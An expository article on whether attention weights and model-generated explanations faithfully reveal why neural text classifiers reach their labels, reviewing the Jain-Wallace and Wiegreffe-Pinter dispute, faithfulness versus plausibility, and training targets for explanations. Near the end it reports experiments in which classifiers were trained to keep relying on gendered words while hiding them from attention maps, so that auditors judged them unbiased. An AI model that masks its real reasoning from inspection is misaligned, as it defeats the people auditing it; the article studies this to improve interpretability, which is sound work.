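# Attention weights and trained explanations as evidence of why a classifier decides

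## Two substitutes for seeing a classifier's reasons

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. The standard example, in teaching and in much of the research, is a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" and gives a probability for the label. Most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is hard to find out why a network gave a particular review its label, so people have mostly relied on two substitutes for seeing its reasoning. One is to read the network's attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each word's representation counts towards the output. The other is to train the network to produce an explanation along with its label, and to ask people whether the explanation is good.

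### Why the parameters are little help

Some classifiers are easy to understand. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), a Google Research paper on training models to explain their predictions, describes a system of hand-written rules, such as labeling a review negative if it contains the word "terrible". Anyone can see why that system chose a label, but it gets "This movie was anything but terrible!" wrong, and systems like it rarely do well on hard tasks.

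A word-count classifier is slightly more complex. It learns one number, or parameter, for each word in its vocabulary, adds up the numbers for the words in a review, and outputs "positive" if the total is high enough. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) lists some of the words with the largest numbers in a film-review classifier of this kind. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" count as strongly positive, but so do "animated" and "spielberg", which are a poor basis for judging what a reviewer thought. A person can still see that the classifier relies on these words, because each parameter belongs to a word that can be looked up.

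A neural network first turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The parameters it uses after that don't correspond to particular words, and the effect of each one depends on the others and on the review. The two models that Narang and colleagues trained had about 220 million and 11 billion parameters. Even someone who worked through all the arithmetic by hand and got the same label would not know whether the acting or the director's name had made the difference.

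Knowing a classifier's reasons would be useful, because networks pick up the same shortcuts. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found "spielberg" grouped with genuinely positive words inside a neural film-review classifier. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) measured the damage in a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word in both directions. The LSTM labelled 79.3% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the verdict, which is not much better than chance. The film's genre was one of the cues that stopped working. BERT, a larger network pretrained on general text, lost less accuracy. A good explanation of even a few of the LSTM's predictions might have revealed the problem,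 which its accuracy on ordinary reviews did not.

### What attention computes

Attention comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. The network in Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. A classifier produces one output, so it needs only one such average. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the version described here on film reviews and other texts.

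Take the review "the acting was terrible". The encoder, the part of the network that turns each word into a vector, produces four vectors, h₁ to h₄. Then:

1. A small function with learned parameters of its own gives each vector a score, eₜ. Suppose the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 3.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and sum to 1: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ).
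3. The network multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results: c = Σₜ αₜhₜ.
4. A final layer multiplies the combined vector c by its parameters θ and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1: ŷ = σ(θ · c).

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| acting | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| terrible | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |

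The exponential exaggerates differences, so "terrible", which scores two points higher than "acting", gets more than seven times its weight. People usually present such weights as a heatmap, which shows the review with the heavily weighted words shaded dark. Here only "terrible" would be dark, and the obvious reading is that the classifier output "negative" because of that word.

Computing the label from the weights also requires the vectors. The final layer multiplies and adds, then squeezes the sum into a probability. Each word's vector therefore contributes its weight times θ · hₜ to the sum, where θ · hₜ is the total the final layer would produce from that vector alone. Suppose θ · hₜ is 0 for the first three words and −3 for "terrible", which has a weight of 0.81. The sum is then 0.81 × −3, or about −2.43, which gives a probability of 0.08 that the review is positive.

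### What the weights apply to

The example shows that a weight alone does not determine a word's contribution. If the 0.81 had fallen on "was", whose total is 0, the word would still have contributed nothing. Something similar happens in transformers, the networks behind current language models, which stack many layers of attention. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites a 2020 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that a transformer may put a high weight on a word whose vector is small, particularly a frequent word that carries little information.

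A bigger difficulty is that each vector represents a word together with its context. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted each vector to summarise the words before and after its own as well, so their encoder reads the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the two results at every position. When the network scores "was", the vector at that position may already contain a good deal of information about "terrible". Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that an attention weight in such a classifier pertains to a word in its context, although people read it as pertaining to the word alone.

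Suppose, as an extreme case, that the encoder has spread the negative sentiment evenly across the four vectors, so that the final layer would get −2.43 from any of them. Since the weights sum to 1, every possible set of weights gives −2.43 and the same probability of 0.08. A heatmap where "the" is the darkest word would accompany the same prediction as one where "terrible" is darkest. Jain and Wallace suspected that a milder form of this explained their results. In their account, the network computes attention from vectors that all the words may have influenced, and people then present the weights as if they referred to the original words. They tested a simple encoder in which each vector depends only on its own word, and there the attention weights agreed much better with other measures of a word's importance.

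In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much mixing occurs in the 12-layer version of BERT. They calculated how sensitive each vector was to small changes in each input word, and expressed the sensitivities as shares of the total. The median share of a vector's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

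The mixing is less complete than that suggests, because the texts averaged 58 words and word-pieces, and an equal split would have given each of them under 2%. In the last two layers, a vector's own word was still the largest single contributor about 70% of the time. A simple learned transformation could also recover the original word from 93% of the final vectors. So the vector at the position of "terrible" is still recognisable as that word's vector, even though most of what shaped it came from elsewhere in the text. Brunner and colleagues' measure is only a linear approximation to what the network does, so the exact percentages are probably less reliable than the downward trend.

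### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating two good qualities, either of which an explanation can have without the other. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process that led to the prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

The word-count classifier gives an example of each. Suppose it labels the review "Spielberg directs a moving story" positive, and the whole positive total comes from the number attached to "spielberg". The explanation "the story is moving" is plausible but unfaithful, because readers would accept it even though it had nothing to do with the label. The explanation "the review contains the name Spielberg" is faithful because it reports what produced the label, but most readers would find it implausible as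 a reason to think the reviewer liked the film. The second explanation is the useful one for someone trying to repair the classifier.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge unfounded confidence.

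Explanations of text classifiers mostly take one of two forms. A highlight marks words or sentences in the input; an attention heatmap is one kind. A written explanation is free text that the model generates about its own prediction, and it can give reasons that the input doesn't state. Narang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" refers to the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. No highlight could supply that reason, since it isn't in the sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, still uses these two forms and adds chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer.

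Human ratings can show whether an explanation is plausible, but Jacovi and Goldberg hold that they are no use for judging faithfulness. Raters who understood the model well enough to check the explanation against its reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote also fails, because people write down what should have decided the matter, while a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. Experimenters therefore change the model or its input and observe the effect. Sun describes all such tests as proxies, since nobody can observe the reasoning directly, and notes that they rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

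Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so every method will misdescribe what the model did on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. This seems right, and it affects how to interpret the attention experiments, since several of them work by producing counterexamples.

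### What each substitute assumes

Attention weights are appealing as evidence because they take no extra work to obtain and the network used them in computing its output, whereas a written explanation may have played no part in that computation. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper for what was then a common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

The underlying assumption, as they and Tutek and Šnajder describe it, is that the words with high weights are responsible for the prediction. This holds only if a high weight means that the vector changed the output, and if the vector represents the word printed at its position. The arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt both. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that the assumption often failed in practice, and others soon disputed how much followed from their experiments. *Attention Degradation,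 Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the evidential value of attention weights as contested, and notes that the earlier studies mostly concerned encoder models doing classification, a narrower class than the text-generating models now in wide use.

Narang and colleagues argue for trained explanations by comparing neural networks with people, who are also black boxes. Nobody can inspect a film critic's neurons, so we ask the critic to explain, and they argue that neural networks should be able to explain themselves too. Their model, WT5, outputs a label followed by an explanation such as "the acting was terrible". They consider human ratings the most reliable way to judge these explanations. A rater sees the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and says whether the explanation supports the label.

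This assumes that an explanation which seems to a rater to support the label also reports why the model chose it. But the rater sees nothing from inside the network. A rater shown the Spielberg review would approve "the story is moving" and probably reject the true account. Jacovi and Goldberg give text generators trained on human explanations as their example of a method where plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. That is weaker than saying such explanations are unfaithful, and some may well be faithful. The comparison with people is a good argument for wanting explanations in ordinary language, but whether to believe them depends on what the training rewarded.

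### Four training targets

A training target is the quantity that training pushes a model to improve. Researchers who have tried to optimise explanation quality have defined it in at least four ways.

The simplest training target is similarity to explanations that people wrote. For *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) collected 14,121 claims with the accompanying articles and explanations from the BBC, Full Fact and FactCheck.org. The FactCheck.org data had no long explanations, so they used the article's title instead. They trained models to generate the journalist's text from a claim and its evidence. Training maximises Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, S), the summed log-probability of each word yᵢ of the human explanation given the words before it and the input S. The sum has no term for how the model reached its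 own verdict. The journalists explained why a claim was false, not why a network would label it false. WT5 also learned its explanations by imitation, and the human ratings were used only afterwards, to test it.

An explanation generator can also be trained to earn high human ratings. Feher and colleagues had crowd workers rate generated explanations for self-contradiction, hallucination, convincingness and overall quality, then trained models to predict the ratings. For contradiction and hallucination, the best models' predictions had a correlation of around 0.7 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They built the predictor to reduce manual evaluation, but it could also supply the ratings for this kind of training. Training a generator for convincingness is almost by definition training it for plausibility. Contradiction and hallucination are stricter criteria,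 but they compare the explanation only with itself and the evidence, not with the model's reasoning.

A third target is simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. Hase and Potts (2026) train language models for simulatability in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In one set-up, they add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second language model, the simulator, sees both and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Training then favours reasoning that states the cue's influence when removing the cue changes the answer, and that does not claim an influence when the answer stays the same.

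Hase and Potts do not judge whether deferring to the professor is sensible, and the model may keep doing so as long as its reasoning makes this clear. Under this target, "the review contains the name Spielberg" would be a better explanation than "the story is moving", because only the former lets an observer predict what happens when someone deletes the name. The target assumes that two models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many tests of faithfulness. An explanation could predict a model's outputs very well and still describe a different process from the one the model uses.

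The fourth target is agreement with the measured influence of the input words. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, estimate how strongly each word of a prompt influenced the model's answer and how strongly it influenced the explanation the model generated afterwards. They rank the words by each estimate and compare the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks.

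Suppose "terrible" influences the label "negative" most, followed by "acting", "was" and "the". An explanation scores 0.8 if it only swaps the first two words, and −0.8 if it draws most on "was", then "the", "acting" and "terrible". Admoni and colleagues sample five explanations for each answer and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest.

Like simulatability, and unlike the first two targets, this target involves measuring the model. But the measurement covers only which words of the prompt led to the explanation, not what the explanation says about them, so an explanation could draw on the right words and misdescribe their role. Ranking words by influence also tends to assume that each word contributes separately, which Jacovi and Goldberg record as an assumption without endorsing it. That assumption easily fails, as in "anything but terrible", where the first two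 words reverse the meaning of the third.

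## Different attention weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a classifier's prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They also expected different weights to produce a different prediction, since otherwise two heatmaps that highlight different words would fit the same output equally well. They tested both expectations on a type of classifier that was standard in 2019 and found that neither held consistently.

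The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM, in which each word's vector includes information from the surrounding words, with an attention layer on top. A comparison model used the same attention layer on a simple encoder that processes each word separately, called the averaging encoder. It was about as accurate as the LSTM at classification, but clearly worse at answering questions.

Seven of Jain and Wallace's datasets have two possible labels. Two contain film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has single sentences averaging 19 words, and IMDb has reviews averaging 179. The others are tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, posts about baseball or hockey from 20 Newsgroups, business and world news stories, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for recognising diabetes and the other for telling chronic from acute anaemia. Jain and Wallace also included question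 answering and SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

They compared attention with two measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. A word's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. For leave-one-out, they deleted the word, ran the classifier again and recorded how far the output moved.

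Kendall's τ (tau) compares two rankings of the same words. If C is the number of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D). It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four words make six pairs, so two rankings that differ on one pair have a τ of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

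The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. The two figures in a cell are for the two classes in the dataset.

| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
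| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |

For the LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients ordered about 55% of word pairs the same way, hardly better than chance. With the averaging encoder, they agreed on about 83% of pairs.

τ counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review are irrelevant, and their order is close to arbitrary under any measure, so they add noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the result. Noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average at least 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either of them. It should have affected the averaging encoder too.

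In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) tried to limit the noise by using the Pearson correlation, which depends mainly on the few words with large values. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. Their LSTM read the text in one direction only, so these results aren't strictly comparable with Jain and Wallace's. Still, the gap between about 0.1 and 0.72 on the same newsgroup posts suggests that attention and gradients often pick out the same few words and disagree about the rest, a possibility Jain and Wallace had left open. This matters because people reading a heatmap look mostly at the darkest words.

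There is also no agreed standard to compare attention with. Jain and Wallace say they don't regard gradients as the truth. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods in 2021 and found only slight agreement among any of them. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion for judging them at all. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that this criterion assumes one of the methods is already nearly ideal. The correlations therefore seem to be weaker evidence against attention than people thought in 2019.

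### A worked example

The test of alternative weights doesn't need a second measure of importance. For example, suppose the review "the acting was terrible" has the same weights as before, 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, and each word's evidence, θ · hₜ, is 0 for "the", −0.2 for "acting", 0 for "was" and −3 for "terrible". The weighted sum is about −2.45, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of 0.08 that the review is positive.

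If we swap the weights of "was" and "terrible", the sum becomes 0.11 × −0.2 + 0.04 × −3, or about −0.14, and the output rises to 0.46. The classifier goes from confident to nearly undecided, so the weights matter a great deal in this case.

Suppose instead that the LSTM has spread the effect of "terrible" over the whole sentence, and the evidence is −2.9, −3, −3 and −3. The weighted sum is then about −3.0 and the output is 0.05. The same swap does not change the output at all.

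| Weights (the, acting, was, terrible) | Output with evidence 0, −0.2, 0, −3 | Output with evidence −2.9, −3, −3, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.11, 0.04, 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.04, 0.11, 0.81, 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

To do this for thousands of texts, Jain and Wallace needed one measure of how much the output changed and another of how much the weights changed. For outputs they used total variation distance, TVD = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|, where i runs over the labels. With two labels, this is the change in the probability of "positive". It is 0.38 for the swap with separate evidence and 0 for the swap with mixed evidence.

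For weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence. The building block is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ), which measures how far one set of weights p departs from another set q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two, ᾱ:

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ ᾱ)

The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has nonzero weight in both. Swapping the weights of "was" and "terrible" gives a JSD of 0.43.

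### Shuffling the weights and searching for new ones

For every text, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the trained attention weights 100 times, kept the vectors unchanged, and took the median change in the output. In many texts the median was small even though the original weights were concentrated on a few words. Their main example is an IMDb review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The attention fell heavily on "waste", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

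Jain and Wallace then searched deliberately for misleading weights, those with the highest possible JSD from the original ones that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They looked for several sets at once and favoured sets that also differed from one another. For the "waste of time" review, they found weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01. They comment that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. In most of the datasets, a large share of texts had alternative weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69.

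Some of this insensitivity comes from the sigmoid rather than the vectors. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6, and any sum below about −3.9 gives an output under 0.02, which is within the tolerance. The search could therefore strengthen the evidence for "negative" by any amount, or weaken it by about 15%, without exceeding the tolerance. When a classifier is very confident, a tolerance on the probability is a loose test of whether the weights mattered.

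The results were different on the Diabetes dataset. When the classifier labelled a patient diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives fairly close to the original weights. For patients it labelled not diabetic, very different weights gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few terms in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops if the attention weights on them are low. A negative result rests on the absence of such terms, so no particular word in the summary is the reason for it. That makes sense, and it means that a heatmap can be more trustworthy for one of a classifier's labels than for another.

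Mohankumar and colleagues offer an explanation for the general pattern that fits the mixed-evidence example: a weighted average of nearly parallel vectors comes out much the same whatever the weights are. They measured how alike the vectors in a text are with conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each vector and the text's average vector. Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in their LSTMs, while randomly directed vectors scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

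To test this explanation, they also trained an LSTM with an added penalty for conicity. On IMDb, the penalty lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights of these LSTMs changed the outputs substantially. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they altered the suspected cause and the effect changed with it. The explanation doesn't cover every case, though. The ordinary LSTM for Diabetes had a fairly high conicity of 0.61, perhaps because an average over some 1,900 words can hide a few vectors that differ from the rest.

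### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within the year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation experiments but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. One of their objections was that Jain and Wallace's standard was too strict, because attention offers *an* explanation of a prediction, and the existence of other explanations doesn't make it false.

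They add that alternatives were bound to exist. An average IMDb review has 179 attention weights, which a two-way classifier reduces to a single number. Matching the original output puts one constraint on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds another. That leaves 177 directions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative.

How convincing the objection is depends on why the alternative weights give the same prediction. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, describe a review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a favourable label. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "terrible", each word's vector has evidence of −3, and neither vector contains information about the other word. Weight on either word gives an output of 0.05. A heatmap that marks only "terrible" is incomplete, but it correctly identifies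 where the evidence came from. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence works well in this case.

It works badly for mixed evidence. If "was" has evidence of −3 only because its vector absorbed the effect of "terrible", a heatmap that marks "was" correctly shows that the vector carries evidence but wrongly suggests that the word does. Jain and Wallace's experiments count alternative weights equally whether they arise from repeated clues or mixed evidence. They recognised that a prediction might have several good explanations and would want a model to highlight all of them, but they allow that someone else might accept one that is sufficient. The experiments on conicity suggest that similar vectors, and not just repeated clues, account for a good part of the prediction's insensitivity to attention weights.

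The same argument can be made mathematically for transformers, where each attention unit, called a head, outputs a whole vector. Matching a vector exactly is harder than matching one number, but Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can still produce the same output if the text is long enough. A head in BERT works with vectors of 64 numbers, so weights that reproduce its output must satisfy at most 64 equations, plus one requiring them to sum to 1. For any text of more than 65 tokens (words or word-pieces), infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same result.

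They suggest splitting each set of weights into a component that cancels out when the head combines the vectors and a component that affects the output, which they call effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, a well-known peak of attention on the marker that separates sentences disappeared when they looked only at effective attention, so the peak had made no difference to what the heads computed.

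*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) qualifies Brunner and colleagues' proof. They treated the weights as if they could be chosen freely, but a transformer has to compute them from other vectors and may be unable to produce most of the alternative weights. How far the output determines the weights also depends on the size of those vectors.

Naim and Asher go further and argue that the right version of attention is unique. They modify effective attention so that the weights still sum to 1. They report that ordinary weights and misleading weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's set-up reduce to the same modified weights, and that substituting different modified weights changes the prediction. They also claim to prove that the modified weights are never negative, but they can be. For three words with evidence 1, −1 and 0 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and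 0.01, their method gives modified weights of 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

Even without that error, the resulting weights are unique because the calculation discards every difference that has no effect on the prediction. If all four words in "the acting was terrible" had evidence of exactly −3, the same calculation on the evidence would turn any set of weights into 0.25 for each word. This correctly shows that the weights made no difference, but it doesn't show that "terrible" was the reason for the prediction.

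### Whether weights can be separated from the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. A trained component computes them from the vectors, and training adjusted that component together with everything else. Jain and Wallace replaced the trained weights separately for every text, and never showed that any single model would produce the misleading heatmaps. Ju and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that Bibal and colleagues cite, go further and call the manipulation meaningless because a network with inserted weights is no longer a trained model.

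That seems too strong. Inserting weights is a reasonable way to test whether the output depended on them, and the experiment still shows that the prediction for the "waste of time" review did not depend on the weight being where it was. But it can't establish that the alternative heatmap is an equally good account of what the model does, since the model would not have produced it. Jain and Wallace noted that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

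### Four further tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same LSTM design and six of the same datasets. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained LSTMs in which every word always had the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. On SST and the two news datasets it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the two news datasets, writing that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case. One of the dropped datasets, 20 Newsgroups, had produced the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table. This weakens the general case against attention,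 but someone reading a heatmap from such a classifier still can't tell from it that the weights were unnecessary.

Next, to see how much the weights vary anyway, they trained the classifier from eight different random starting points and measured the JSD between the resulting weights. The weights hardly changed on SST, but they varied a good deal for the non-diabetic patients in Diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. This variation is also a reason to distrust heatmaps for that class, because two equally good classifiers may highlight different words. Jain and Wiegreffe, who led the two papers, mention high variation between runs as possible evidence against faithfulness in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023).

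Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test used the attention weights in a simpler classifier, a small network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights fixed in advance. If the LSTM's attention had learned which words matter, its weights should help a classifier without access to context. The last row of the table uses weights from a model they trained to have misleading attention, the subject of their fourth test.

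| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Misleading model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and the weights the simple network learned for itself. The misleading weights did far worse than equal ones on SST and IMDb. Anemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its many positive cases, a handful of telling words, and misleading weights that were closer to the originals. So the LSTM's attention favours words that are useful for the task and isn't arbitrary.

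The simple network's performance does not show whether the LSTM itself relied on those words. Highlights made by a careful human reader might also help the simple network, even though they would contain no information about the LSTM. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it computed the weights. If it tends to give more weight to positive words in reviews it has classified as positive, the weights may pass some of its prediction to the simple network.

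For the fourth test they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where b is the original model, a is the imitator, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. This meets their own objection, because one set of parameters has to produce the misleading weights for every text. The results for two of the datasets show how much the cost varies.

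| Dataset | λ | F1 of the imitator | Average change in output (TVD) | Average change in weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDb | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDb | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
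| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate in most of these classifiers, but that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search considerably exaggerated how easy. In a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", that search could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained imitator still spread its weight over several. On SST, the weights could change almost without limit without changing the predictions.

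The IMDb results look worse for attention than this summary suggests. With λ at 0.001, the imitator's F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, though its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. The same weights reduced the simple network's F1 to 0.700. An LSTM can therefore classify film reviews well even when its attention weights are a misleading guide to which words matter, presumably because the vectors at the other positions also carry the evidence. Ordinary training doesn't lead to such weights, which is the main point in Wiegreffe and Pinter's favour, but you couldn't detect them from the model's accuracy.

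*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective (2022)* repeated this kind of adversarial training and found that attention values remained tied to the mutual information between the vectors and the output, which measures how much a vector reveals about the prediction. This would fit the idea that attention tracks how informative the vectors are, even when it no longer corresponds to the input words.

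### What each side conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that misleading weights exist for LSTMs on some tasks, and they say this is a reason to be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They also agree that it is sensible to require a unique explanation if the aim is to understand how the model links its input to its output. If an explanation only has to be plausible, they argue, it does not need to be unique, and researchers should judge attention by asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

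According to Jain and Wiegreffe, Jain accepted at the time that researchers should study the attention component rather than individual heatmaps, and that a prediction can have several valid causes. But Jain asked why researchers still present heatmaps of a few examples, and whether attention shows which of those causes the model used. Neither of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections answers the second question. Their third test comes closest, but it measures how useful the weights are to another model.

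By 2023 the two had agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, which depend on the dataset and the model. Judging from the experiments, attention appears more likely to be faithful when the classifier needs it, a few words are decisive, and each vector stays close to its own word. The positive class in Diabetes meets these conditions reasonably well. A film-review classifier that mixes its evidence does not, so its heatmap is better treated as a suggestion about which words to test.

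Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) used datasets with a gender bias to train classifiers that relied on words such as gendered pronouns, and added a penalty for attending to those words. The classifiers kept using the words, but the words no longer showed up in the attention maps, and people who inspected the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. An auditor who has only the attention maps could not detect that the classifiers still relied on those words.

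*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks (2019)* found that altering the weights did much more damage when a model compares two texts or generates one than when it classifies a single text. In a single-text classifier, a word's weight depends only on that word's vector, so the attention layer acts much like a gate that scales each vector. The encoder could have had a similar effect by scaling the vector itself. When a model answers a question about a passage, the right weights depend on the question. Single-text classification, where most of this dispute took place, is therefore probably one of the less favourable settings for attention.

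The scale of current language models adds a further difficulty. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer computes about 160,000 separate attention patterns for a 100-token input, and they consider attention no longer very useful for explaining single predictions. It may still help researchers work out how such models work in general.

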